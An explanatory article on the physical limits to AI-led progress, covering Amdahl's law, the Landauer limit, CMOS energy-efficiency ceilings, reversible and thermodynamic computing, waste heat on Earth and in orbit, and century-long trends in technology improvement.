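# Physical constraints on AI progress: energy, materials, thermodynamics and biology as limits on computing-led innovation

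## What physical constraints are and why they matter for AI forecasts

A computer can copy a program in seconds, but building a power plant, bringing a new alloy into use or testing a drug in patients takes years. Much of that gap comes from physical constraints, which are limits that energy, matter, heat or biological processes place on the speed, scale or cost of an activity. They matter for forecasts about artificial intelligence because AI speeds up reading, calculating and designing far more readily than pouring concrete or a tumour's response to treatment. They also apply to AI itself, which depends on chip factories and power stations.

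In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, imagined an AI smarter than Nobel laureates in most fields, running as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. Even this AI would have to wait, because cells and animals live at a fixed pace, hardware takes time to build, and many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. Amodei compares adding intelligence in such cases to an air force hiring more pilots when it has run out of planes. On this view, forecasters should ask how much extra intelligence helps with a particular task, and how soon.

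### Hard limits, rate limits and costs

People use the phrase "physical limit" for several different things, and a forecast can go badly wrong by mixing them up.

A hard limit is a bound set by physical law that no design can pass under the stated assumptions. For example, erasing one bit of information at a given temperature releases a certain minimum of heat, known as the Landauer limit after the physicist Rolf Landauer. Engineers can approach that minimum but not go below it, though they can change the assumptions by running the machine colder or erasing fewer bits.

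A rate limit is a physical step that is possible but takes a minimum amount of time. Hebenstreit, Convexalius and colleagues asked eight senior biomedical researchers what held their projects back (*What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, 2025). One pointed to an experiment that measured an effect three months after an intervention. More money could make that experiment larger, but it could not shorten the three-month wait.

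Investment can lower some costs. Amodei notes that the price of reading a genome has fallen by several orders of magnitude in a couple of decades. The price was high because of the machines available at the time, and better machines lowered it.

Physical limits are easily confused with costs and delays. In a passage on laboratory hardware, *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists the availability of GPUs, the chips that run most AI, among the "hard physical limits" on AI-led science. A GPU shortage, however, depends on factories, orders and lead time, which is the time between deciding to build something and having it work. The same passage recommends developing more efficient chips, which is sensible advice for reducing a cost.

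Rate limits are harder to classify because they often come from the method used to answer a question, not from the question itself. If biologists could learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals, the months an animal study takes would no longer slow them down. Amodei relies heavily on this point. He argues that constraints which look fixed in the short run become more pliable in the long run, and that intelligence gradually makes it possible to get around most of them, except physical laws. He may well be right, but his argument doesn't establish how long this will take.

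Legal and social delays differ from physical ones, though the two usually occur together. A drug trial has to wait both for the drug to act in the body and for a committee to approve the study. Hebenstreit and colleagues collected figures on approval and review times. Ethics approval takes 50 to 138 days on average. In one study peer review took 17 weeks, although reviewers spend only about six hours on each review per round, so nearly all of that time is waiting. A legislature or a journal could shorten such delays without any new science, at some risk to the protection that review provides. People disagree about how much these delays limit progress. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), a reply on an economics blog, accepted much of Amodei's picture but treated institutions and law as tighter constraints, and so expected slower progress.

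### Convergence, and the argument from bits and atoms

Technological convergence is the combining of several technologies, such as AI, robotics, batteries and biotechnology, so that advances in one raise the value of the others. Its best-known advocate is the World Economic Forum, whose *Technology Convergence Report* (2025), written with the consultancy Capgemini, describes a three-stage cycle. First, technologies combine. Then the chains of firms that turn inputs into products merge and reorganise around the combination, and the Forum reserves the word "convergence" for this stage. Finally, wide adoption lowers costs, which makes further combinations possible. The idea comes from W. Brian Arthur's *The Nature of Technology*, in which new technologies are combinations of older ones and become building blocks for later ones.

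This is a claim about physical constraints because it proposes that one technology can loosen another's bottleneck. When the World Economic Forum (2025) launched the report, it gave the example of software that tests materials virtually before anyone synthesises them. The lithium-ion battery is a fuller example. According to the World Economic Forum's *Technology Convergence* (2026), heavy materials and inefficient chemistry held batteries back until lighter materials and better chemistry arrived together, and smartphones and wearable devices followed. The Forum argues that when technologies build on one another in this way, several limits can move at once, and faster than they would singly. The press release for that second report, the World Economic Forum's *Technology Convergence Is Redefining Competitive Advantage* (2026), makes the boldest claim, that the main bottlenecks to competitive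 advantage "are no longer time or materials" but the links between digital tools and physical operations.

The Forum's claim is about competitive advantage, which a firm gains by doing better than its rivals. If all of them wait four years for a grid connection, none gains an edge. The claim could therefore be true of companies and still be little evidence of how fast a whole field can move. The Forum's evidence (a survey of 2,000 executives for the first report, plus interviews, workshops and case studies) is suited to identifying what managers find difficult. The reports cannot show how often combinations fail, because the researchers chose ones that already had established applications.

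Kuang and Bheemaiah (2026), writing for the World Economic Forum in *What technology convergence looks like in practice*, are more careful than the Forum's press release. They acknowledge that convergence "does not eliminate constraints" but moves them to where the physical and the digital meet. Lithium-ion batteries, for example, brought new problems with heat, charging speed and the supply of critical materials. According to the Forum, electric cars appeared in the late nineteenth century, then stalled for decades because batteries were immature and nobody had built the charging, manufacturing and maintenance infrastructure they needed. Even technologies that reinforce each other can face delays this long.

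The sceptical case comes from Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and Palantir. He separates "bits", meaning software, data and networks, from "atoms", which *Flying Cars, AI, and Peter Thiel’s Myth of Stagnation* (2025), a critical reply, lists as energy, transportation, manufacturing and medicine. In a 2022 interview with UnHerd, Thiel called computing "a narrow zone of progress" beside "limited progress in the world of atoms". His examples go back to his 2011 essay *The End of the Future*. He observed there that travel speeds had risen for centuries, through sailing ships, railways, cars and aircraft, and then fell when the supersonic Concorde left service in 2003. He also observed that oil cost more in real terms in 2011 than in the crisis of 1979–80, and that nuclear power had never delivered the electricity "too cheap to meter" promised in 1954.

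Thiel has since clarified that the claim was about velocity, which had slowed but "wasn't zero". Dubach's *The Physics Department That Slowed Down* reports that remark alongside US productivity figures. Total factor productivity growth, the growth in output that extra labour and capital do not explain, averaged about 1.7% a year from 1947 to 1973 and has averaged 0.4% since 2004. The slowdown is real, but because these figures cover the whole economy, including computing, they cannot show that physical technology stalled while computing advanced rapidly. They do suggest that progress in computing was too small, or too confined, to raise the overall rate.

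Thiel attributes the slowdown mostly to fear and regulation rather than physical limits. He told the Hoover Institution that discoveries may have become harder in some fields, but that the deepest cause was fear of dangerous technology, with nuclear weapons as the main example. The Spectator's *‘I’ve been allergic to AI for a long time’* (2025) includes the complaint that the atoms part of the economy "is regulated and it's hard to ramp up the power". If that diagnosis is correct, the past fifty years are a poor guide to what is physically possible, though they may still be useful for predicting what will happen if the rules stay as they are.

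### Amdahl's law

Both camps accept that some steps are fast and others slow. We can partly calculate how much the slow ones matter, using arithmetic that the computer architect Gene Amdahl set out in 1967 for machines with many processors.

Suppose a process takes one unit of time, and some tool speeds up a share p of it by a factor s. The untouched part still takes 1 − p. The improved part now takes p/s. The new total is (1 − p) + p/s, and the overall speed-up is the old time divided by the new:

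speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If a 24-month project is half desk work and half physical testing, the share that can be sped up, p, is 0.5. Doing the desk work ten times as fast cuts it from 12 months to 1.2, so the whole project takes 13.2 months and is 1.82 times as fast. If the desk work were instantaneous, the 12 months of testing would remain, and the project would be twice as fast. As the desk-work speed-up, s, increases, the overall speed-up approaches a limit of 1/(1 − p).

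| Share of the process that speeds up | Tenfold speed-up of that share | Hundredfold | Instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.37 | 1.42 | 1.43 |
| 50% | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

When AI can speed up only a small share of the work in a field, improving the AI further hardly changes the field's overall pace. As that share approaches 100%, the overall gain depends almost entirely on the last few per cent of slow work. In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Duraisamy estimates that perhaps 90% of the work in pure mathematics is open to AI, which gives a possible tenfold acceleration. For commercial aviation the estimate is perhaps 30%, which gives about 1.4 times the current pace, because prototypes, certification, factories and fleets remain slow. Duraisamy presents these shares as guesses, and the ordering of the fields is more credible than the numbers.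 *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) gives a similar ordering, in which theoretical fields may speed up first and other fields in proportion to how well they clear their validation bottlenecks.

Hebenstreit and colleagues do the same calculation in months. Their hypothetical biomedical project takes 36 months, of which 24 are cognitive work and 12 are physical, and 3 of those 12 are biological waiting that cannot be shortened. They assume a very advanced AI speeds up the cognitive work a hundredfold and the compressible laboratory work 25-fold. The project then takes 3.6 months. The three months of waiting rise from 8% of the total to 83%, and no further improvement could bring the overall gain above twelvefold. If laboratory work does not speed up at all, the project takes 12.2 months, a gain of only about threefold. Most of the difference between a threefold and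 a tenfold acceleration therefore depends on how much AI shortens the nine months of compressible laboratory work. Seven of the eight researchers in the survey thought the assumed speed-up of experiments was too high.

Amdahl's formula assumes that the process stays the same, which is its main weakness for forecasting. The year of testing in the 24-month project, for example, might consist of two six-month tests, one after the other. If the team can run them side by side, testing takes six months, and with instantaneous desk work the whole project becomes four times as fast, twice the supposed maximum speedup. Dropping one test as unnecessary has the same effect. The tests can't overlap when the second depends on the result of the first, which is why Amodei's point about experiments in sequence matters so much.

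The formula also concerns the time to finish one fixed task. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) contrasts it with Gustafson's law (1988), under which extra processors do more work in the same time. Robotic laboratories often gain in this way. One automated chemistry system that Hebenstreit and colleagues describe handled 16 samples in parallel and completed 688 experiments in eight days, roughly forty times the manual rate, without needing any reaction to run faster. Running more attempts at once raises the odds that one succeeds, which can be very valuable even when each attempt takes as long as before. Economists extend the fixed-task logic to whole economies in models with "weak links", necessary tasks whose low output limits total output.

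### Energy, power and energy density

Many physical constraints are limits on energy, and people confuse its units in everyday speech. Energy is the capacity to do work or produce heat. Its basic unit is the joule, which is about the energy needed to lift a small apple by one metre. Power is the rate at which something uses or delivers energy, and one watt is one joule per second. A watt-hour is the energy that one watt delivers in an hour, or 3,600 joules. A kilowatt, a megawatt and a gigawatt are a thousand, a million and a billion watts.

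Energy and power can be limiting separately. A robot that draws 500 watts from a 2-kilowatt-hour battery runs for four hours. A larger battery would let it run longer, but would also add weight that the robot must carry. A data center that draws a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, needs that power at every moment of full operation. A region that generates plenty of energy over a year may still lack the spare power to supply the data center on a winter evening.

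Energy density is the energy stored per unit of mass or volume. A good lithium-ion cell stores roughly 250 watt-hours per kilogram. Petrol stores about 12,000, although an engine loses most of that as heat. This gap matters little in a phone but is a serious problem for a long-haul aircraft.

### Kinds of evidence

Calculations from physical law set limits that no design can exceed, but they don't show when a technology will reach them. Long records of price and performance show how fast a technology improved in the past. Forecasters can use them to estimate dates, but only by assuming that past conditions will last. Observations of data center construction show how long projects actually take, but they don't separate the time due to permits, finance and engineering.

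Laboratory tests can isolate one step, but they can also overstate the improvement. Hebenstreit and colleagues warn that a dramatic gain on a subtask does not necessarily shorten the whole project, and that the measured gain depends heavily on whether the comparison is with a person working by hand or with good existing automation. Clinical trials are the most direct test of whether a drug helps patients, and their dates show how long that test takes. Records of robots and vehicles in use include failures that demonstrations miss, though operators choose the routes and tasks.

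Economic models show what follows from their assumptions. *The Novelty Bottleneck* describes its simulations as instantiations of its model that do not "prove" it. Investment returns depend on the price backers paid as well as on the technology. Correlations need the most care. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (2025) reports a strong correlation between using AI and supercomputers together and producing research that is both highly novel and highly influential. But teams with access to a supercomputer also tend to have money, staff and reputation, and the correlation alone cannot show whether the computing or these other advantages explain the result.

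## What physics allows: calculated limits on the energy cost of computing

In 1961, Rolf Landauer at IBM calculated the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, now called the Landauer limit. Today's chips use millions of times that much energy for a single arithmetic operation, which suggests that AI hardware has a lot of room to improve. How much of that improvement engineers can achieve depends on where the energy goes.

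### The least heat an erased bit releases

A one-bit memory cell holds either a 0 or a 1. Erasing it means setting it to 0 whatever it held before, which reduces the number of physical states it could be in from two to one.

Physicists measure that kind of uncertainty with entropy, S = k ln W, where W is the number of equally likely states and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Erasure lowers the cell's entropy from k ln 2 to zero. The second law of thermodynamics forbids a fall in total entropy, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. Surroundings at temperature T gain entropy Q/T when they absorb heat Q, and therefore

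Q ≥ kT ln 2

At 300 kelvin (27 °C), kT is 4.14 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Multiplying by ln 2 (0.693) gives a minimum of 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules to erase one bit, so one joule could erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) uses this limit as a yardstick for learning machines.

A few philosophers of physics dispute the reasoning, but most physicists accept the result, and experiments support it. *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing* (Rolandi, Abiuso and colleagues, 2026) cites demonstrations with colloidal particles, nanomagnets and molecular magnets. In 2016 Jeongmin Hong and colleagues flipped a nanomagnetic bit at 300 kelvin for about 4.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules, 44% above the minimum.

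Running a computer colder lowers the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, but saves no energy overall on a warm planet. At 3 kelvin, an erasure could release a hundredth as much heat as at 300 kelvin. A refrigerator would then have to move that heat up to 300 kelvin, and even a perfect one needs 99 joules of work for each joule it removes. The total is again kT ln 2 at room temperature.

### Why chips use far more

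*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) lists typical amounts of energy used inside chips made with CMOS, the transistor technology behind nearly all digital processors. The multiples in the last column are these amounts divided by the Landauer limit.

| Operation | Energy (joules) | Multiple of the Landauer limit at 300 K |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing one bit, theoretical minimum | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ | 1 |
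| Switching one logic gate | 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻¹³ | 35,000 to 35 million |
| One 16-bit arithmetic operation | 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ | 50 million |
| Sending one bit across a chip | 6 × 10⁻¹³ | 200 million |
| Reading one bit from external memory | 5 × 10⁻¹² | 1.7 billion |

Fetching a single bit from memory takes about 33 times as much energy as doing arithmetic on two 16-bit numbers, because of the wiring. Sending a signal along a wire requires charging the wire, and the charge needed per millimetre has hardly changed as transistors have shrunk. A modern chip contains kilometres of wiring. Magen and colleagues found that wires already accounted for about half of the power that chips used for switching in 2004.

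Thermal noise raises the energy a reliable transistor needs above the Landauer minimum. An energy barrier keeps a transistor in its state, and random thermal motion carries it over the barrier with a probability of roughly e^(−E/kT), where E is the barrier's height. A barrier of only kT ln 2 would fail half the time. NVIDIA's H100, the data center GPU that Ho and colleagues take as their reference, has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 billion cycles a second. If a tenth of the transistors switch in each cycle, the chip makes about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ switches a second. Even a failure rate of one in 10²⁰ switches, or about one error every seven seconds, requires a barrier of about 46 kT, which is 66 times the Landauer minimum.

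Faster erasure also takes more energy, because kT ln 2 is the minimum only for an infinitely slow erasure. Rolandi and colleagues show that, for a broad class of noisy devices, the minimum heat beyond kT ln 2 is inversely proportional to the time allowed.

### A ceiling for the present kind of chip

Ho and colleagues turned these costs into an estimate of how efficient CMOS chips could ever become. They measure efficiency in FLOP per joule, where a FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two numbers. The count means little without the precision, which is the number of bits used to store each number. Their formula for the energy of one operation has a term for transistors and a term for wires:

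E = (Q × Nₜ) + (C × L × N × V²)

In the transistor term, Q is the energy lost per switch and Nₜ is the number of switches per operation. In the wire term, C is the capacitance per metre (the charge each metre of wire stores per volt), L is the average length of a wire, N is the number of wires charged and V is the supply voltage. Charging and then discharging a wire releases CLV² of energy as heat.

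| Quantity | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch, Q | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ J | 10⁻¹⁸ J |
| Switches per 4-bit operation, Nₜ | 30 | 3,000 |
| Wire capacitance, C | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ F/m | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ F/m |
| Average wire length, L | 12.5 nm | 190 nm |
| Wires charged per operation, N | 30 | 3,000 |
| Supply voltage, V | 0.1 V | 0.6 V |

The range for Q is 10 to 100 times the Landauer limit, to allow for reliability, which agrees with the noise estimate above. The paper gives the limit as 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which is kT rather than kT ln 2, but the difference is negligible compared with the width of the range.

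Ho and colleagues estimate the number of switches by counting the transistors in a circuit. A multiplier for 4-bit whole numbers needs 368, which they round down to 300 to allow for a tighter layout. Typically about 10% of a chip's transistors switch in a cycle, so their low estimate is 30. Their high estimate assumes ten times as many transistors, to cover control logic, and that all of them switch. That overhead looks realistic judging by the H100, which has roughly 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it completes per cycle. If a third of them serve 16-bit arithmetic, that is still ten times what a bare multiplier would need.

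The low ends of the wire ranges rest on more optimistic assumptions. Capacitance per metre has stayed at the top of its range since at least 2007, and the industry's 2022 roadmap projects no fall for 15 years, so the low figure assumes a tenfold reduction that nobody clearly knows how to achieve. The shortest wires would be about a twentieth of today's length. Transistors could in theory switch at 0.036 volts, compared with about 0.7 today. Ho and colleagues use 0.1 volts as their lower limit, because at 0.036 volts "on" and "off" are so hard to tell apart that correcting the errors would probably cancel out the energy savings.

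The paper makes an arithmetic error in its range for the wire term alone, 1.5 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per joule, which follows from the table only if voltage is not squared. Squaring it, as the formula requires, gives 2.4 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁹. The error has little effect on the conclusion. At the geometric midpoint of every range, the whole formula gives 9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule with voltage squared and 4 × 10¹⁵ without.

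The published central estimate of the limit, from random sampling across the ranges, is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule at 4-bit precision. One standard deviation is a factor of five either way. Long multiplication pairs every digit of one number with every digit of the other, so the energy required rises with the square of the number of bits. The 16-bit limit is therefore a sixteenth as high, at 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per joule. The H100 achieves about 1.4 × 10¹², which leaves room for a 207-fold improvement, with a range of about 40-fold to 1,000-fold within one standard deviation.

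The estimate counts only the wires inside the arithmetic unit, not trips to external memory, so a working computer would be less efficient. But it also excludes analog chips, optical connections, chips that compute inside their memory, and circuits that recover their energy, which might do better. It is therefore a ceiling for one technology, not a hard limit, and such ceilings have been exceeded before. Ho and colleagues cite a forecast that the technology of 2005 would reach at most about 10 billion 64-bit operations per joule. The H100 performs 34 trillion of these operations a second on 700 watts, or about 49 billion per joule.

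Even this ceiling leaves plenty of room for larger AI systems. In a summary of the paper, Ho and colleagues calculate that the world's entire primary energy use in 2021 could power about 10³⁵ 16-bit operations in a year on the best possible CMOS chips, about ten billion times the computation used to train GPT-4. Electricity was also a small part of the cost of computing in 2023, when an H100 cost about $30,000 and five years of power for it cost about $3,000. The energy ceiling will matter more for cost if chips become much cheaper.

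### The gap in 2026

The right comparison is now the Rubin GPU, which is two generations newer than the H100 and in full production. NVIDIA lists it at 4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision and 35 × 10¹⁵ at 4-bit. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct*, the chip's power rating has risen from 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts. Dividing speed by power gives its efficiency in operations per joule.

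| Precision | CMOS ceiling (FLOP per joule) | H100 | Rubin | Room above Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | 1.4 × 10¹² | 1.7 × 10¹² | about 170-fold |
| 4-bit | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | not supported | 1.5 × 10¹³ | about 310-fold |

At 16-bit precision the efficiency gain over the H100 is only about 23%. Most of the progress has come from doing the same work with shorter numbers. The 4-bit gap is wider because Rubin's 4-bit arithmetic is about nine times as fast as its 16-bit arithmetic, rather than the sixteen times expected under the square rule.

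The figures for whole data centers are close to these. NVIDIA puts 40,000 Rubin GPUs in a 100-megawatt site, which gives 1.6 × 10¹² FLOP per joule at 16-bit and 1.4 × 10¹³ at 4-bit. That allows 2.5 kilowatts per GPU, including networks and cooling, so NVIDIA probably assumes the chips will run below their full rated power.

Comparing figures for different precisions can make the ceiling look much closer than it is. NVIDIA also advertises 50 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations a second, which it says relies on compressing data as the chip runs. Comparing that figure with the 16-bit ceiling would suggest that only a 13-fold improvement remained.

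### Adding up software, chips and energy

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a research note from the institute Forethought, estimates how much room is left to improve software and chip technology and to expand chip production. It expresses all three as growth in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better software, so halving the operations a program needs counts the same as doubling the hardware.

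| Source of growth | Room left (orders of magnitude) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Software | about 12 | comparison with human learning |
| Chip technology | about 2 with CMOS, about 6 near the Landauer limit | energy per operation |
| Chip production | about 5 on Earth, 9 more in space | available solar energy |

The note's estimate for software is about 13 orders of magnitude in the version released on 14 February 2025 and about 12 in a later version dated 17 March 2025. With the later figure, the total is about 23 orders of magnitude using energy captured on Earth and about 32 using the Sun's whole output.

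The software estimate has the least to do with physics. In the February version, Davidson and colleagues start from an estimate that a human learns over a lifetime with about 10²⁴ FLOP, and they assume that GPT-6, then a future model, would need 10²⁹ to train. If an operation in the model is worth as much as one in a brain, software could become five orders of magnitude more efficient before it matched human learning. Better data, and algorithms better than the brain's, might add another 4 to 12. The February figure of 13 orders of magnitude is the midpoint of a range from 9 to 17. That range spans a factor of 100 million, so the drop from 13 to 12 is small compared with the uncertainty.

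The chip estimate comes from physical law and the assumption that each operation erases ten bits. An 8-bit operation takes two 8-bit numbers and produces one, so eight bits are lost, and the note rounds this up to ten to account for intermediate steps. At 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule, the limit is 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. The note puts current chips at about 10¹³ FLOP per joule, 6.5 orders of magnitude below that limit. Rubin's 8-bit figure is 7.6 × 10¹², so the gap is about the same in 2026.

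Ten erasures is too few for any ordinary circuit, because information is lost at the gates inside a multiplier as well as at its output. An AND gate, for example, takes in two bits and puts out one. Scaling up the transistor count from the CMOS model gives between 120 and 12,000 switches for an 8-bit operation. If each switch erased one bit at the Landauer minimum energy, the ceiling would be ten to a thousand times lower than the note's. To get down to ten, a circuit would have to clear its intermediate results without erasing information. That requires a good deal of reversibility, yet the note presents its figure as a limit for non-reversible computing.

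In another sense ten is too many, because most of the work in AI is matrix multiplication, which uses each stored number in many operations. No physical law requires the machine to erase that number after each use.

The calculated gap between a computer's energy use and the physical minimum depends heavily on what is counted. *Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) estimates that a language model uses about 1.8 joules per token, a fragment of a word. It compares this with the minimum energy needed to erase 12 bits, roughly the information in the token itself, and finds that current systems use 5 × 10¹⁹ times the minimum. However, producing a token takes around 10¹² operations. Allowing ten erasures per operation reduces the gap for the same hardware to a factor of about 6 × 10⁷.

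### Reversible and thermodynamic computers

Landauer's limit applies to erasure, so a computer that erased less could in principle use less energy per operation than the limit implies. Reversible computing aims to do this with logic gates that keep enough information for their inputs to be recovered from their outputs. Charles Bennett proved in 1973 that any computation can be done reversibly. The machine records each step, copies out the answer, then runs backwards to return its working memory to the blank state, which requires extra memory and extra steps.

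The circuits must also recover their electrical energy. An ordinary chip connects a wire abruptly to the power supply and loses about as much energy in the resistance as the wire stores. If the voltage rises gradually instead, doubling the time it takes roughly halves the loss. Circuits designed this way, called adiabatic circuits, save energy by running slowly, so more chips are needed to keep the same total output.

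Takahashi and Hayashi identify a way to undercount the energy a computation uses. A machine supplied with blank memory can record any amount of information while releasing almost no heat, but blanking that memory beforehand takes at least kT ln 2 of energy per bit. A claim to have beaten the limit is sound only if it includes that energy, or if the machine restores its own memory at the end of each cycle.

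Hardware for reversible computing is at an early stage. The London company Vaire Computing reported in September 2025 that its first test chip had recovered energy in a bank of capacitors and in a shift register, a simple circuit that passes bits along a line. The chip did not demonstrate computation with reversible logic gates. The company plans a 2027 processor for running AI models.

Digital chips use energy to overcome thermal noise. A thermodynamic computer instead lets its components fluctuate, and its designers set the forces between them so that the components drift towards the answer. The machines researchers have built so far are small electrical circuits with fluctuating voltages. Most results for machine learning tasks come from simulation.

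Whitelam (2025), in *Training thermodynamic computers by gradient descent*, simulated a thermodynamic computer on a standard test of recognising handwritten digits. It got 92.0% right, against 97.3% for the digital network it was trained to imitate. Whitelam estimates that a physical version would use about 10⁵ kT per image, while the digital network uses 5 × 10¹² kT, more than ten million times as much. The estimate covers the inputs, the connections and the heat released, but not the electronics needed to read a signal barely above the noise. It also assumes that the digital network uses a picojoule (10⁻¹² joules) for each multiply-and-add, a figure from 2014. Rubin's 4-bit arithmetic uses about an eighth of that energy, which would still leave the thermodynamic computer with an advantage in the millions if the readout used little energy.

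In a later simulation, described in Whitelam (2026), *The thermodynamic freedom of a thermodynamic computer*, the machine closed the gap in accuracy, reaching 97.25%. Feeding in the problem gradually brought it within about 40% of the best efficiency that thermodynamics allows at its speed. It took a little over twice as long to produce an answer. Rolandi and colleagues derive a general form of this trade-off, in which greater speed or accuracy requires more heat. They find that the most efficient way to drive such a machine requires knowing the answer in advance, so they also work out schemes that come close to that efficiency without knowing the answer.

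### Heat on a planetary scale

Nearly all the energy a computer draws ends up as heat. Removing that heat from a single building is an engineering problem, but the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space, which sets a separate limit on computing at planetary scale.

*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) calculates how long energy use could grow before waste heat brought the Earth's surface to 100 °C. The Earth absorbs about 3.8 million exajoules of sunlight a year (an exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules), and people use 633 exajoules. Seen from space, the planet radiates as if it were at about 255 kelvin. The power a body radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature (the Stefan-Boltzmann law), so at 373 kelvin (100 °C) the Earth would radiate 4.6 times as much. Human energy use could therefore grow about 22,000-fold before reaching that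 limit, which would take 67 years at 15% growth a year.

No improvement in computer efficiency would raise this ceiling, but the date of reaching it depends heavily on the assumptions. The calculation takes Nachtrieb and Smith's growth rate for AI's electricity demand, 15% a year, and applies it to all the energy the world uses. If only AI's use grew at that rate, starting from the 1.5% of world electricity that they attribute to it, reaching the ceiling would take a little over a century. That 1.5% looks high, since Davidson and colleagues put the share of all data centers at 1 to 1.5% and attribute only 10 to 20% of that to AI.

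Boiling is also a poor choice of limit, since people would want to stop long before then. Ignoring climate feedbacks, waste heat would cause one degree of warming if energy use rose to about 95 times today's level. Total energy use would reach that level in 30 years if it grew 15% a year, and in a little over 200 years if it grew at the 2.1% average of the past six decades.

More fundamentally, the model takes the growth rate as an input. Demand in the model doesn't slow when energy becomes expensive or chips become more efficient, although Nachtrieb and Smith list both as likely to slow it. The 67-year figure assumes uninterrupted exponential growth and is not a forecast that growth will continue. The paper presents solar collection in space as the obvious next step, and Smith works at the rocket company Blue Origin.

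The heat added to the Earth also depends on the energy source. Fossil fuels, fission and fusion add heat that the Earth would not otherwise have received. Solar power on the ground mostly uses sunlight that would have warmed the surface anyway, although dark panels absorb more of it than pale ground does. This favours the solar route in Forethought's note, but the scale is extreme. It estimates that solar power on Earth could raise energy capture about 3,000-fold. A 3,000-fold increase over all primary energy would equal a third of the sunlight reaching the planet, which is more than today's panels could convert even if they covered the whole planet. The share falls to about 6% if the increase is measured against electricity alone.

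### Heat in orbit

Data centers in orbit would avoid the planetary limit by releasing their heat directly into space. SpaceX has applied for permission to launch a constellation of them, and Nachtrieb and Smith describe companies counting on near-constant sunlight and free cooling from the vacuum. This cooling needs no water, but it is not otherwise free. A vacuum carries no heat away by contact, which is why a vacuum flask keeps coffee hot, so an orbiting computer must radiate away all the heat it produces.

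The power radiated by each square metre of surface is

P = εσT⁴

where ε, the emissivity, is 1 for a perfect radiator, and σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. A good radiator with an emissivity of 0.9 at 330 kelvin (57 °C) gives off about 605 watts per square metre from one side. A one-gigawatt data center would therefore need about 1.65 square kilometres of radiating surface. A flat panel that radiates from both sides could be half that size, about 0.83 square kilometres.

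Sunlight makes the task harder. At the Earth's distance, the Sun delivers about 1,360 watts per square metre. A pale panel that faces the Sun and absorbs a fifth of this light takes in about 270 watts per square metre, nearly half of what that side can radiate. Operators would have to keep the panels edge-on to the Sun, and in low orbit the Earth's infrared radiation would still warm them.

Hotter radiators can be smaller. At 350 kelvin, the one-sided area falls to 1.3 square kilometres. But the chips limit how hot the radiator can run. NVIDIA specifies coolant entering its Rubin racks at 45 °C (318 kelvin), and a radiator at that temperature throughout would need 1.9 square kilometres.

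None of this rules out orbital data centers. Solar panels that convert 30% of sunlight would need about 2.5 square kilometres to supply the same gigawatt, so the radiators would be smaller than the panels. The physical problem is mass, because if radiators weighed an illustrative 5 kilograms per square metre, the two-sided version alone would come to over 4,000 tonnes.

### From a ceiling to a date

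How soon chips reach the CMOS ceiling depends on what designers decide to improve and how fast factories can adopt new processes, neither of which is in the formula for the ceiling. Rubin's 170-fold gap at 16-bit precision is a little over seven doublings in efficiency. Ho and colleagues report that the efficiency of GPUs at 32-bit precision has doubled about every 2.7 years, and at that pace chips would reach the ceiling in about 20 years. At the pace at which 16-bit efficiency has improved since NVIDIA launched the H100 in 2022, they would need about a century.

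## How fast physical technologies improve compared with computing

Predicting when a technology will reach a physical limit requires knowing how fast it improves, and rates of improvement differ enormously between technologies. Since 1890, the number of calculations per second that the best machines can do has grown by more than a third every year. Over much the same period, the energy that the best batteries store per kilogram has grown by about 3% a year. Both figures come from *A functional approach for studying technological progress* (Koh and Magee, 2008).

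### A century of information and energy machines

Koh and Magee grouped machines by function (storing, transporting or transforming) and by whether they act on information or energy, so that the comparison wouldn't depend on how any one device fared. For each group they chose measures that reflect a design trade-off, such as watt-hours per kilogram. They gathered figures from journals, government reports and industry yearbooks, kept the best value achieved in each period, and fitted a curve that grows by a fixed percentage a year.

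| Function | Information technology | Gain per year | Energy technology | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storing | Data per unit of volume | 20.8% | Energy per kilogram | 2.8% |
| | Data per dollar | 26.2% | Energy per dollar | 3.1% |
| Transporting | Bandwidth | 18.9% | Power times distance | 13.2% |
| | Bandwidth, allowing for cable length and cost | 19.1% | Power times distance, per dollar | 4.3% |
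| Transforming | Calculations per second | 36.8% | Engine power per kilogram | 5.3% |
| | Calculations per second, per dollar | 30.9% | Engine power per dollar | 6.4% |

At 2.8% a year, performance doubles in about 25 years. At 36.8% it doubles in about two.

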